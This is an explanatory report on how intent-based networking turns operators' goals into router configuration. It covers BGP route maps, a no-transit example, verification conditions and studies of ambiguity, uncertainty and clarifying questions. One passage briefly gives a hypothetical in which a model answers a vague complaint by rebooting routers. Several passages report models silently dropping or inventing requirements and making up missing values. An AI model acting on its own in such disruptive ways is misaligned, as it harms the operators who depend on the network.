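# Errors in Translating High-Level Intents into Network Configuration

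## How a goal becomes router configuration

In intent-based networking, an operator states what a computer network should achieve, and software works out the settings for each device. The statement may come from an engineer or, more recently, from an AI agent. The software has to translate this statement about outcomes into text that a router can execute, and the meaning can change during translation. Understanding where this happens requires some knowledge of what routers do.

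### Routers, routes and filters

Data travels in small units called packets. A router receives each packet on one link and sends it out on another, which it chooses by looking up the packet's destination address in a forwarding table. Most entries in the table are for prefixes, which are blocks of addresses that share their leading bits. For example, the prefix 104.20.0.0/20 covers the 4,096 addresses whose first 20 bits match those of 104.20.0.0. Its two halves are 104.20.0.0/21 and 104.20.8.0/21. When a table holds both the /20 and one of its halves, the router uses the entry for the longer, more specific prefix for the addresses that both cover.

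The internet consists of autonomous systems (ASes), each a network under one administration. No central authority fills these tables, so ASes use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to learn from each other which prefixes they can reach. The protocol's specification, *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006), defines a route as a set of destinations together with the attributes of a path to them. One attribute, the AS path, lists the ASes that the announcement has passed through. Another, the community, is a 32-bit tag such as 100:1. The operator who attaches a community decides what it means, except for a few reserved values.

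A BGP router stores the routes its neighbours announce, applies its import rules to them, picks the best remaining route for each prefix and installs it for forwarding. Its export rules then determine which neighbours it announces that route to. Rekhter and colleagues assume that a router announces only routes it uses itself, so an announcement amounts to an offer to carry traffic for that prefix.

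Operators write import and export rules as route maps. A route map is a numbered list of entries, each of which permits or denies routes that match its conditions and can also change them. Cisco's *About Route Maps* explains that entries are checked in a fixed order until one matches. A route that matches no entry is denied. To permit such routes instead, operators can put an empty permit entry at the end of the list, according to *Route Maps* in the manual for FRRouting, an open-source routing package. An access control list (ACL) has much the same form and also ends in an implicit deny, but it filters packets, typically by their addresses.

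Route maps belong to the control plane, the protocols and settings by which routers decide which paths to use. The data plane consists of the resulting forwarding rules and the ACLs that routers apply to each packet. An operator who steers traffic with BGP therefore controls it only indirectly, by using route maps to filter the announcements from which routers choose paths. Some goals cannot be achieved this way, because BGP supports only policies that are compatible with forwarding by destination address alone.

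### From request to running network

The idea of managing a network as a whole, rather than device by device, is older than the term "intent". *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia et al., 2022) traces it to a management model of the International Telecommunication Union, in which business objectives passed down through layers to individual devices, and to policy-based management, in which software translates general rules into device settings. The term comes from research on autonomic networks, which were supposed to manage themselves but still needed people to tell them their purpose.

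RFC 9315, by Clemm and colleagues, records the consensus of a research group and is not an internet standard. It defines intent as a set of operational goals and outcomes, stated "without specifying how to achieve or implement them". Keeping traffic from one region out of a second region, unless it is going there, counts as intent. Setting up a tunnel from A to B over path P does not, because the path is already part of the solution. A firewall rule that blocks traffic to one prefix unless it comes from another is not intent either; Clemm and colleagues class it as an access policy. They also complain about "intent-washing", or relabeling old products with the new word, so the label is weak evidence of what a system does.

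A goal passes through six stages. It begins as a request, usually in ordinary language. Clemm and colleagues expect the software to ask the user about missing parameters and conflicts, and the user to confirm a refined version. The result should be a specification, which states the intent precisely enough for a program to check whether a network satisfies it. In the compilation stage, a compiler, an engineer or a language model produces the configuration, the text on each device that determines how it exchanges routes and handles packets. A verifier then uses a model of the network to check the configuration against the specification. If the configuration passes, management software installs it on the devices. In the last stage, called assurance, the operator's tools keep monitoring whether the network still does what the operator asked.

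RFC 9315 groups these activities into fulfilment and assurance and describes two loops that span them. In the inner loop, software compares the observed behaviour with the intended behaviour and adjusts the configuration without human involvement. The outer loop includes the user, who reads the reports and may change the intent. The validation step in the RFC's diagram is on the return path and uses observations of the live network. Checking a configuration before any device runs it comes from a separate research tradition, network verification. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) treats such checks as a gate that an agent's proposed changes must pass.

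### No transit, written three ways

A hypothetical company buys internet access from two providers, A and B, so that it stays online if one fails. Its two border routers are R1, which connects to Provider A, and R2, which connects to Provider B. The company's goal, in English, is "Never carry traffic between our two providers", a policy engineers call "no transit".

The reason is money and capacity. *ACORN* (2022), a paper on verifying routing, explains that providers charge their customers for carrying traffic, while networks that peer with each other exchange their customers' traffic for free. The company is a paying customer of both A and B. If traffic from A reached B through the company's routers, the company would be carrying it unpaid and using up capacity on links it pays for.

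A small mistake is enough to cause this. *Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks* (Sriram, Montgomery and colleagues, 2016) defines a route leak as the spread of announcements beyond their intended scope, and this is the first type in its classification. A network with several providers learns a route from one of them and passes it on to another, making a "hairpin turn". The other provider often accepts the route because providers prefer a route from a customer to the same route from a peer. Traffic then flows through the customer and still reaches its destination, unless the volume exceeds the customer network's capacity. In one such incident, Telekom Malaysia leaked about 179,000 prefixes.

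Another case closely matches the company's situation. On 24 June 2019 Allegheny Technologies, a company in Pennsylvania, passed routes from one of its providers, DQE Communications, to the other, Verizon, which announced them to the rest of the internet. The routes were unusually attractive because software at DQE had split large prefixes into more specific ones. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, lost about 15% of its global traffic at the worst moment, according to its own account, *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet*, which the Internet Society republished. Levy (2019), in *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts*, reconstructed the event for Cloudflare from public routing archives and found that the leak lasted just over two hours. Levy noted that DQE's announcement to Allegheny might have been legitimate,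 because outsiders do not know what the two had agreed, and routing data record what networks announced but not what they intended.

For the specification, the goal has to become a statement about something a program can inspect. The usual choice is routes: the company announces to Provider B no route that it learned from Provider A, and to Provider A no route that it learned from Provider B. Tang, Beckett and colleagues (2022), in *LIGHTYEAR*, which presents a verifier for BGP, use the same example and write one direction of it as a logical formula. In the company's terms, every route r on the link from R2 to Provider B must satisfy

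¬FromA(r)

FromA is a "ghost attribute", a field that exists only inside the verifier. It becomes true when a route enters from Provider A, it is false for routes that enter anywhere else or originate inside the company, and no other rule changes it. Real announcements have no such field, so the configuration needs a stand-in, and a community will do. R1 tags every route from Provider A on entry, and R2 rejects every route with that tag on exit. In Cisco's syntax the lines that matter are:

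```
! Router R1, facing Provider A
route-map FROM-A permit 10
 set community 100:1 additive
router bgp 100
 neighbor 192.0.2.1 remote-as 64501
 neighbor 192.0.2.1 route-map FROM-A in
 neighbor 10.0.0.2 remote-as 100
 neighbor 10.0.0.2 send-community

! Router R2, facing Provider B
ip community-list standard LEARNED-FROM-A permit 100:1
route-map TO-B deny 10
 match community LEARNED-FROM-A
route-map TO-B permit 20
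router bgp 100
 neighbor 198.51.100.1 remote-as 64502
 neighbor 198.51.100.1 route-map TO-B out
```

On R1, the route map FROM-A accepts every route from Provider A and attaches the tag 100:1; the word "additive" keeps any tags the route already has. The "send-community" line makes R1 include tags in the routes it announces to R2. On R2, entry 10 of TO-B rejects routes with the tag, and the empty entry 20 lets everything else through. The "neighbor" lines apply each route map to a connection and a direction, and without them the route maps have no effect. A mirrored configuration with a different tag handles routes from Provider B.

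This text refers to transit and providers' traffic only in names that the engineer chose and the router ignores. The policy depends on the configuration of both devices together. It also requires that no other rule in the network strip the tag between R1 and R2, a requirement that appears in neither route map. Tang and colleagues call the need to check this "subtle and easily missed", even though their example network has only three routers.

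### Four conditions for getting what was wanted

Errors can enter at every stage. The scheme below sorts them by which comparison between two neighbouring stages fails. It is this report's own scheme and does not come from any standard or paper.

Let a behaviour be one complete course of events: what the neighbours announce, which links fail, and what the company's routers accept, pass on or drop as a result. A single configuration has many possible behaviours, since the company does not control its neighbours' announcements. Four sets matter:

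- G holds the behaviours that the operator would accept.
- S holds the behaviours that the specification allows.
- M(C) holds the behaviours that the verifier's model predicts for configuration C.
- R(D) holds the behaviours that the real network can show with D, the configuration actually on the devices.

The operator wants R(D) ⊆ G, meaning that whatever the network does is acceptable. Four conditions together guarantee it:

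1. S ⊆ G: the specification allows nothing that the operator would reject.
2. M(C) ⊆ S: according to the model, the configuration satisfies the specification.
3. R(C) = M(C): the model predicts correctly what real devices do with C.
4. D = C: the devices run the configuration that the verifier checked.

The proof is one line: R(D) = R(C) = M(C) ⊆ S ⊆ G.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A network can work well for years with a poor specification because the engineer who wrote the route maps knew what the specification left out. When a condition fails, the operator loses the guarantee, but an outage does not always follow.

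**S ⊆ G.** Suppose the engineer forgets the line "route-map TO-B permit 20". R2 then announces no routes to Provider B, not even the company's own prefix. The no-transit specification still holds because R2 leaks no routes. But Provider B no longer learns from the company how to reach it, so when the link to Provider A fails, the company becomes unreachable from the internet. The specification allows this outcome, even though the operator would never accept it.

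Tang and colleagues deal with the problem by adding a second property, which requires that if a customer announces its prefix to the network, the route eventually reaches the other provider. In proving this, they found that the router on the customer's side must also remove the tag 100:1 from customer routes or refuse routes that carry it, because R2 would otherwise treat those routes as Provider A's and drop them.

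Restating the goal about traffic as a specification about routes opened another gap. BGP does not stop Provider A from sending the company packets for Provider B's customers, even if Provider A has received no announcement for those destinations. It could use a manually entered route, for instance, and R1 will forward the packets if it has a path. This violates the English goal but not the specification. An ACL on the link from Provider A that permits only packets addressed to the company would block this traffic, but someone would have to think to request it.

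Translation software can also get the specification wrong. *An Intent Translation Framework for Internet of Things* (Gu, Jeong and Shim, 2026) proposes using language models to turn requests into structured policy documents and lists four kinds of failure: invalid syntax, choosing the wrong part of the schema, wrong values or units, and fields that are valid individually but contradict each other. Only invalid syntax is certain to fail a check of the document's form. The other three can produce a well-formed document that does not match the user's request.

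A specification can also be too strict and forbid behaviours that the operator would have liked. S ⊆ G still holds, but fewer configurations satisfy the specification. If none do, the compiler finds no solution, which is at least a visible problem.

**M(C) ⊆ S.** Here the specification is correct but the configuration is wrong. If the company adds a third provider, whose routes get the tag 100:3, R2 must reject routes tagged 100:1 or 100:3. In *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write a filter of this kind for several providers. It put four match conditions into a single entry. Batfish, the verifier they used, interpreted the entry as matching only routes with all four tags, so a route with just one of them passed through.

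Omitting the word "additive" can also cause an error. If a rule between R1 and R2 sets a tag for an unrelated purpose without that word, the new tag replaces 100:1, and R2 announces Provider A's routes to Provider B, even though both route maps in the example are still correct.

Verifiers are built to find these errors. When a check fails, the verifier produces a counterexample, such as a route tagged 100:1 that R2 would announce to Provider B, and the engineer can look for the rule that allowed it.

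**R(C) = M(C).** A verifier analyses a model of the routers, and the model can be wrong. For example, Cisco's IOS software leaves community tags out of its announcements to a neighbour unless the configuration contains a "send-community" line for that neighbour. Suppose the engineer omits this line on R1 and the verifier's model assumes that tags always travel with their routes. In the model, R2 receives the tag and rejects the route. On the real network, the tag never reaches R2, and the route goes out to Provider B even though the verifier reported the configuration as correct.

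Differences between vendors make such mistakes more likely. Mondal and colleagues note that Cisco configurations use a separate route map for redistribution, the copying of routes from other protocols into BGP, while Juniper configurations typically use the same policies that control BGP route import and export. A model that applied one vendor's rule to the other's devices would predict the wrong set of announcements. Cisco also warns that, even within its own products, the same route map may work differently depending on the feature that uses it.

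The guarantee requires only that R(C) ⊆ M(C), not that the two be equal. The model must include everything the real network can do, but it may also include things the network cannot do. Tang and colleagues use such a model for properties such as no transit. It allows any sequence of announcements that the connections and filters permit, regardless of which links are up, so a successful proof also holds when links or routers fail. Models of this kind occasionally produce counterexamples that could never occur on the real network.

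**D = C.** The configuration on the devices may differ from the one the verifier checked. In the simplest case, installation succeeds on R1 and fails on R2. Timing can also cause errors, even when every device accepts its new configuration. Suppose the company wants to change its tag from 100:1 to 100:7. The old and new configurations are both correct, but if R1 changes first, it marks routes with 100:7 while R2 still rejects only 100:1, and the company leaks Provider A's routes until R2 is updated. The company could prevent the leak by first configuring R2 to reject both tags. Bilal and colleagues therefore consider deploying a new configuration without temporary violations harder than finding one.

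Later, an engineer may fix an urgent fault by hand and leave the edit in place. Clemm and colleagues describe a broader phenomenon, "intent drift", in which a network that once met its intent gradually stops meeting it, and they make detecting it part of assurance. How much assurance can detect depends on what it compares. Comparing the text on the devices with the approved text tests whether D = C. Monitoring the announcements that leave R2 tests the real behaviour against S, so it can also expose a wrong model, but only for behaviours that occur during the monitoring. Neither comparison involves G. If the specification omitted the company's own prefix, both would pass even though Provider B's customers could not reach the company over their direct link, and the operator would probably learn of the problem from those customers.

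## Ambiguous and incomplete requests

"Never carry traffic between our two providers" is an unusually clear request. It has no exceptions, uses no local names and applies regardless of the rules already on the routers. When a request is less clear, the translation software has to choose one reading, which the specification S describes. If the operator meant a different one, S allows behaviours outside the intended set G, so S ⊆ G fails before any configuration exists. A verifier cannot detect this error because it checks the configuration against S.

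### What requests leave out

The simplest gap in a request is a missing value. *LLM-Driven Intent-Based Privacy-Aware Orchestration Across the Cloud-Edge Continuum* (2026) tested a language model on requests for placing software and routing traffic. One request required hosts communicating with host 4 to pass through the backup switch. It did not name the specific pairs of sender and receiver that the software needed, and the model produced a policy that applied to no traffic. A validator caught the error because it required at least one concrete flow. When a sentence combined several demands, the model often met only the first. Splitting the sentence, or listing every location and switch by name, made the failed requests succeed.

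Other requests use terms that have no definite meaning in a router's configuration. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an operator complains of slow communication and asks for a fix. The model responds by rebooting the routers on the path, which the request does not forbid. In a more typical case, from *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations* (2025), a university wants to block ChatGPT's websites in all exam areas during the final exam period. Someone has to find OpenAI's address prefixes, the parts of the network that serve the exam rooms, and the dates.

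Sometimes the missing fact is in the operator's own records, and the model has to look it up because reading the request more carefully won't reveal it. In one failure that *NetInspector* (2026) reports, a model compared a rule for the address 19.16.1.1 with a contradictory rule for the group "dorms". It reported no conflict because it had no access to the records showing whether the address belonged to the group. In another, it accepted a guaranteed minimum of 40 Mbps alongside a cap of 60 Mbps because 40 is less than 60, without considering whether the link had 40 Mbps left to guarantee.

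Vendors' different terms for the same feature also cause problems. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (Alsamarneh and Alhussein, 2026) gives the example of a switch port that retains the hardware addresses of its devices after a reboot. Cisco's keyword for this is "sticky" and Juniper's is "persistent-learning". An operator trained on Cisco equipment may well ask for sticky addresses on a Juniper switch.

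The hardest omission to spot is how a new rule should interact with existing ones. Suppose the company requests, in English, that R2 announce a customer's prefix to Provider B. R2's route map TO-B rejects every route with the tag 100:1 and then permits everything else. The request allows the new entry to go either above or below the rejection. If it goes above, R2 will announce the prefix even when it learned the route from Provider A, which breaks the no-transit policy. If it goes below, it has no effect.

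### Where a new rule belongs

Mondal, Bjørner and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Ambiguity in User Intent for LLM-based Network Configuration Synthesis*, studied this last kind of ambiguity and built a prototype called Clarify to resolve it. Their example starts from a route map with three entries:

```
! Reject routes that originated in AS 32
route-map ISP_OUT deny 10
 match as-path D0
! Reject routes for the prefixes on list D1
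route-map ISP_OUT deny 20
 match ip address prefix-list D1
! Accept routes whose local preference is 300
route-map ISP_OUT permit 30
 match local-preference 300
```

Local preference is a number with which a network ranks routes internally.

The user now asks for a new entry that permits routes carrying the community 300:3 whose prefix is 100.0.0.0/16 or a part of it no smaller than a /23. The entry should also set the metric of these routes to 55. The metric, also called MED, is a hint to a neighbouring network about which of several links to use. The request deliberately omits any reference to ISP_OUT. GPT-4, a language model, writes the entry correctly, but the entry can go in four places.

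Take a route for 100.0.0.0/16 that originated in AS 32 and carries the community 300:3. With the new entry at the top, the router permits the route and sets its metric to 55. With the new entry at the bottom, the route meets entry 10 first, and the router denies it. Working through the other positions gives the following outcomes for routes that satisfy the new entry's conditions:

| Position of the new entry | Origin in AS 32 | Other origin, local preference 300 | Other origin, other local preference |
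|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Permitted, metric 55 | Permitted, metric 55 | Permitted, metric 55 |
| After entry 10 | Denied | Permitted, metric 55 | Permitted, metric 55 |
| After entry 20 | Denied | Permitted, metric 55 | Permitted, metric 55 |
| Bottom | Denied | Permitted, metric unchanged | Permitted, metric 55 |

The two middle positions give the same results because list D1 contains no part of 100.0.0.0/16, so no route can match both entry 20 and the new entry. The four positions therefore produce only three different policies, and the user has not specified which one they want.

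Clarify finds out by asking. To describe how, Mondal and colleagues treat a route map or ACL as a list of entries E₁, …, Eₙ, with the implicit deny written out as the last one. The entry that handles a route r is the first one that matches it:

h(r) = Eᵢ, where i is the smallest index for which Eᵢ matches r

The user wants to insert a new entry E\*, after which some function h′ will say which entry handles each route. Three conditions describe the functions h′ that a single insertion can produce:

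1. For every route r, either h′(r) = h(r) or h′(r) = E\*. The old entry still handles the route, or the new one takes over.
2. If h′(r) = E\*, then E\* matches r.
3. Suppose E\* matches both r and r′, and the user wants r to stay with its old entry and r′ to go to the new one. Then h(r) comes before h(r′) in the list, so that E\* fits between them.

The formula in the paper also allows h(r) and h(r′) to be the same entry, but the explanation beside it correctly rules this out. If the user wanted to permit the route for 100.0.0.0/16 from AS 32 but still deny one for 100.0.8.0/21 from AS 32, no position for the new entry would work, because entry 10 handles both routes. The new entry would need narrower conditions.

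When the conditions hold, Clarify finds the position by binary search. It collects the existing entries that overlap with E\*, meaning that at least one route matches both, and keeps them in order. It takes the middle one, constructs a route whose outcome depends on whether E\* comes before or after that entry, and shows the user both outcomes. The user's answer rules out half of the remaining entries, and Clarify repeats this with the other half. With n overlapping entries there are n + 1 distinct positions above the implicit deny, so the user answers at most ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ questions. That is at most two questions for ISP_OUT, where only entries 10 and 30 overlap with the new one, and at most seven for a list with 100 overlapping entries.

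The questions are easy to answer because they are about behaviour. The user sees a route and chooses between "permit with metric 55" and "deny", without reading the route map. But each answer also affects routes that are not shown. A user who chooses "permit" for 100.0.0.0/16 also exempts from entry 10 every smaller block that the new entry matches, and may not have thought about those blocks.

The verifier Batfish finds the routes on which two versions differ. Mondal and colleagues considered using the language model for this but thought symbolic tools were a better fit, because by this point the inputs have an exact meaning and the task is only to find differences.

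Unlike the algorithm, the prototype can insert a new entry only at the top or the bottom. In the example, a user who wants to keep rejecting routes from AS 32 will choose "deny", and Clarify will put the entry at the bottom. Entry 30 then matches the routes with local preference 300 first, so they keep their old metric instead of the requested 55. Only a middle position would satisfy this user. Clarify also cannot change or delete existing entries. When a user adds several entries in sequence, the positions chosen for the early ones can make a later one impossible to place, even though a correct arrangement exists.

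Clarify has another limit earlier in the process, when it checks the new entry on its own before looking for a position. GPT-4 writes both the entry and a short structured specification of it, and Batfish checks that the two agree. If GPT-4 misreads the request in the same way both times, the check will still pass, so the user has to compare the specification with what they wanted. Mondal and colleagues consider this easy for a single entry, but their preprint, *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (2025), suggests that it takes some care. The request printed there does not mention the /23 limit, yet both the generated entry and the specification contain it. The final version adds the limit to the request, so the omission was probably a slip in the write-up, but it is the kind of discrepancy that the user is supposed to notice.

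### How often the order matters

The position of a new entry matters only when the entry overlaps existing ones. Mondal and colleagues counted overlaps in the wide-area network of a large cloud provider and in a university campus network. For ACLs, they counted two rules as conflicting if some packet matches both and the rules treat it differently. For route maps, they ignored the actions and counted any two entries that a single route can match, so those figures are upper bounds on the number of conflicts.

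| Network | What they examined | With overlaps | With more than 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 237 ACLs | 69 (29%) | 48 |
| Cloud | 800 route policies | 140 (17.5%) | 3 |
| Campus | 11,088 ACLs | 37.7% | 27% of those |
| Campus | 169 route maps | 2 | not reported |

Many of the campus conflicts are harmless. A typical ACL permits one host to reach another and ends by denying everything else. These two rules conflict by the definition above, but nobody would put a new rule after the final denial. Excluding pairs in which one rule's conditions lie entirely within the other's reduces the share of campus ACLs with conflicts to about 18.6%. That figure may be somewhat too low here, because it also excludes narrow exceptions to broad rules, where the order does matter.

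The cloud figures are also incomplete, because Batfish could read only some vendors' configurations. An overlap shows that the order of two existing rules affects some traffic, which is not in itself an error. One can infer that the position of a new rule might also affect traffic. This would happen often enough to matter for ACLs in both networks and for route policies in the cloud, but rarely for route maps on the campus.

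The evaluation of Clarify is small. Mondal and colleagues invented a network with three routers of its own and set about six policies for it, including a ban on transit between two internet providers. Building the network's 14 route maps took 33 calls to GPT-4 and 17 questions to the user. GPT-4 wrote every entry correctly at the first attempt. But the researchers had already broken the network-wide policies into rules for each router, so GPT-4 was never given a request like "never carry traffic between our two providers". They also acted as the users themselves. They call the work a "toy demonstration" and say it needs much more experience with real operators.

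### Asking the operator to confirm

Another system went further and asked the operator to approve every translation. *Hey, Lumi! Using Natural Language for Intent-Based Network Management* (Jacobs, Pfitscher and colleagues, 2021) describes Lumi, a chatbot for campus networks built before large language models were in common use. Lumi picked out the important words of a request, such as places, groups and services, and used them to write a policy in Nile, a small formal language that reads almost like English. It then showed the Nile version to the operator, and compiled and installed the policy only after the operator confirmed it was right.

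Lumi handled missing values through Nile's grammar, which requires every policy to have a target. If an operator wrote "Please add a firewall", the chatbot asked where. Operator confirmation was meant to catch errors that the grammar allowed. In one example, an operator asks Lumi to inspect traffic for students in the dorms, but the Nile version mentions only students. This is a valid policy, but it would inspect every student's traffic. The operator rejects it and says that "dorms" is missing. Lumi then asks whether "dorms" is a location or a service, and adds the answer to its training data.

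The researchers tested Lumi with 26 people, including students, faculty and campus network operators. Each participant had five tasks, such as limiting guests' bandwidth. Participants confirmed 89.5% of the translations immediately. They corrected another 5.7% through the chatbot, and the remaining 4.8% stayed wrong even after feedback. Twenty-three of the 26 completed at least four tasks.

These figures measure translation more than ambiguity, because the participants received ready-made tasks and already knew what they were supposed to want. Jacobs and colleagues do not report how many wrong translations the participants approved, which is the number that matters most for S ⊆ G. Operators who have approved several translations in a row may read the next one less closely.

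The confirmation step also showed each policy alone, without the ones already in force. *Establishing Trust for Using Natural Language for Intent-Based Networking* (Jacobs, Pfitscher and colleagues, 2025) added a module that compares a new policy with every deployed one. It calls a pair ambiguous if no state of the network can satisfy both. Suppose the network already inspects traffic for the dorms, and the operator asks to block UDP, a common transport protocol, for the servers. These requests conflict even though they seem unrelated, because the paths to the dorms and the servers share links, and blocking UDP on those links would also drop the dorms' UDP traffic.

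To see whether such clashes occur in practice, the team compared 213 pairs of network policies that American universities publish on their websites, with both policies in each pair coming from the same university. They judged nine pairs to be ambiguous. In their 2021 paper, they had also examined 213 pairs and found most of the suspicious ones benign, such as a weekly limit of 10 GB next to a daily limit of 5 GB. The more serious case was a university that allowed one kind of video conferencing on one page and banned another kind on a different page. It is unknown whether these contradictions exist in the universities' routers or only on their websites.

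Lumi's module is a classifier trained on 10,000 artificial pairs of policies, so it makes mistakes. On the 213 real pairs it reached an F1 score of 0.947. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of actual clashes that the classifier finds, and 1 is perfect. The score fell to almost 0.8 when the researchers also paired policies from different universities. After an alarm, Lumi asks the operator which of the two policies to keep. Clarify's comparison is exact within Batfish's model, but it covers only the order of rules in a single list. Lumi's classifier can also flag clashes over time periods, bandwidth and shared paths.

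### Uncertainty as a warning

Asking about every translation takes time, so it would help to know which ones are likely to be wrong. One idea is to have the model translate the same request several times and check whether its answers match. Alsamarneh and Alhussein tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that they had further trained on 941 requests and commands for a Juniper switch.

They sampled K translations of each request x, with K set to 5, 10 or 30, and grouped identical ones. If a command c appears n times, its share is p(c) = n/K. The uncertainty of the translation is the entropy of these shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

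U(x) = −Σ p(c) log p(c) / log K

U is 0 if all K samples are identical and 1 if all are different. If four of five samples agree, U is about 0.31. The confidence score is 1 − U.

A sample counted as correct only if it matched the reference command exactly. This strict rule is justified because a small difference in text can change what a command does. For example, two commands in the paper are identical except that one ends in "mac-limit 10" and the other in "mac-limit 1". They score 0.933 out of 1 on a standard measure of text similarity, but the first lets ten devices use the port and the second lets in only one.

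The test set contained 198 requests, most of them deliberately ambiguous. Given the request alone, the model produced the exact command about 20% of the time. Supplying the missing values raised this only to 21%, and supplying the first two levels of the command's keywords raised it to 23%. Supplying a template, meaning the general form of the right command, raised it to 67%, but the template contains most of the answer. In the paper's example, the template and the expected command are identical. The 20% figure does not indicate everyday accuracy, because only 46 of the 198 requests were fully clear.

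Uncertainty predicted inaccurate translations moderately well. Its rank correlation with accuracy was between −0.25 and −0.40 without a template and between −0.52 and −0.59 with one. (A value of −1 would mean that accuracy always fell as uncertainty rose.) An operator with time to review a tenth of all translations would do better to review the most uncertain tenth than a random tenth. Measuring uncertainty with five samples worked nearly as well as with 30.

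The confidence score cannot be used as a probability. If it were well calibrated, translations with a confidence of 0.8 would be right 80% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.27 with a template and between 0.56 and 0.59 without one. Given an accuracy of around 20%, a gap that large means that the model was mostly repeating the same wrong answer. Alsamarneh and Alhussein explain that agreement between samples cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. Many ambiguous requests lead to such errors. For example, if a model always misreads "sticky" in the same way, all 30 samples agree and U is 0.

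They also measured how uncertain the model was about each word of a command. Uncertainty about values, such as a port number, correlated with missing values in the request (0.43 to 0.54 in most settings, and 0.85 with a template). Uncertainty about the vendor's keywords correlated with unclear task descriptions (0.36 to 0.54). Software could use this difference to ask a better question, such as "which port?" instead of "please rephrase". Nobody has yet tested whether such questions help operators.

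### Requests that should be refused

Some requests have no correct translation because they contradict themselves or ask for something the system does not offer. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury, 2026) tests how small models handle such requests. Each request asks for software to be run on a suitable machine, such as one "with at least 4 CPU cores". The models had to translate it into service-level objectives (SLOs), precise requirements such as "CPU cores ≥ 4", or return an empty list if the request was invalid. The study covers software placement rather than router configuration, but both require translating a request into a specification.

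The study covered ten open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 716 requests, of which 195 were ambiguous, contradictory, garbled or unsupported. The best setup refused 191 of the 195. The refusal rate depended heavily on the prompt. With instructions alone, it ranged from zero to 80%, and it rose for all ten models when the prompt also included three worked examples and told the model to reason step by step. The models that reasoned also refused some valid requests, but at most 6.9% of them.

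The hardest kind of contradiction appeared in twelve requests that required the software to run both on the edge, close to the users, and in the cloud. No model refused any of them with instructions alone, but the best setup refused ten. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that such a request looks like a broad preference, which a model can satisfy literally by writing down both locations.

Across all models and prompts, 43% of answers to invalid requests still contained requirements. Most often the model kept the part it could interpret, usually the location, and silently dropped the rest. The result looks like a normal specification, so an operator who sees only that has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

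Models also invented requirements. When asked to keep CPU utilization below 40%, one of the better models added a requirement that the software run on the edge, which ruled out placements the operator would have accepted. In a worse case, a model was supposed to find the machine with the lowest memory use and copy that figure, but it copied the storage figure instead. In the best setups, about 1% of answers contained an invention of either sort, while the two Llama 3 models averaged 61% across all prompts.

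The requests in the main test were short and tidy. Ahmed and colleagues rewrote each one in three more natural styles, with background sentences, a different order or typing errors, and repeated the test with the four models from the two most accurate families. The refusal rate for invalid requests fell in 15 of 16 setups, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When the prompt included examples, the refusal rates of three models fell by 4.4 to 11.4 points, while their F1 scores on valid requests fell by at most 2.5 points. Extra sentences made garbled requests look normal, and lists hid contradictions. The 98% refusal rate is therefore a best case, and a system that relied on it would accept more invalid requests when people write as they usually do. The study used a single cluster of six machines, and larger models may do better.

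### Asking or guessing

Refusing an incomplete request protects the network but leaves the operator without a configuration. Asking is usually better if the operator can supply what is missing, but language models do not do this reliably on their own. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier test in which agents tended to make up missing values instead of asking for them. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that instructions in the prompt do not solve the problem, because the models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training helps but does not fully solve it either. An agent trained by the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of incomplete instructions.

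Questions have costs as well. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, list three: the interruption, the delay, and the trust that an agent loses by asking too much. An agent should ask, they argue, when the expected value of the answer is greater than these costs. In its simplest form, the rule is to ask if

p · L > c

where p is the probability that the guess is wrong, L is the damage from acting on a wrong guess, and c is the cost of the question. If a question takes two minutes of an engineer's time and a wrong filter takes two hours to find and repair, asking pays whenever the guess has more than a 1 in 60 chance of being wrong.

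For changes to routing and access rules, this favours asking. L is large, and later checks do little to reduce it, because a verifier will approve a configuration that faithfully implements the wrong reading. However, p is hard to estimate. Basing it on the model's confidence would make it far too small, given the calibration errors that Alsamarneh and Alhussein measured, and the agent would ask too rarely. Clarify avoids estimating p by comparing the possible results and asking only if they treat some route differently, so it would never ask the user to choose between the two middle positions in ISP_OUT. In their survey of agents for network operations, Bilal and colleagues also want ambiguities resolved or rejected before the software generates a change.

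Pu and colleagues tested how much asking questions helps agents with general office and programming tasks. They removed essential details from the instructions and let agents ask a simulated user. On one set of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved all 100 with full instructions, given three attempts at each. It solved 47 with incomplete instructions and 78 when it could ask questions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking, but GPT-5.2 needed more than twice as many questions. Newer models have since replaced all three. Vague wording could be more dangerous than an omission, because a phrase like "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas a missing detail was easier to notice.

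The same study found that additional questions helped little beyond a certain point. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user's availability and counted its questions over 300 attempts. When told the user was a busy executive, the agent asked 124 questions, and its average progress on the tasks rose by 16.7 points compared with not asking. With no information about the user, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When told a supervisor was sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points, only 2.3 points more for 80 additional questions.

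Jacobs and colleagues accepted that Lumi would ask operators many questions at first. They admit that constant confirmation seems to defeat the purpose of automation, and they let operators keep only the questions they consider critical as they gain experience with Lumi. This makes sense for routine requests, but that experience is a poor guide to which questions are critical, because a request that looks routine can still conflict with a rule the operator has forgotten, as in ISP_OUT.

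Real operators will also be less helpful than the simulated user, which had the complete instructions and could always answer. To decide whether a route from AS 32 should pass, an operator may first need to find out who wrote entry 10 and why.

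## Compilers that compute configuration from a formal specification

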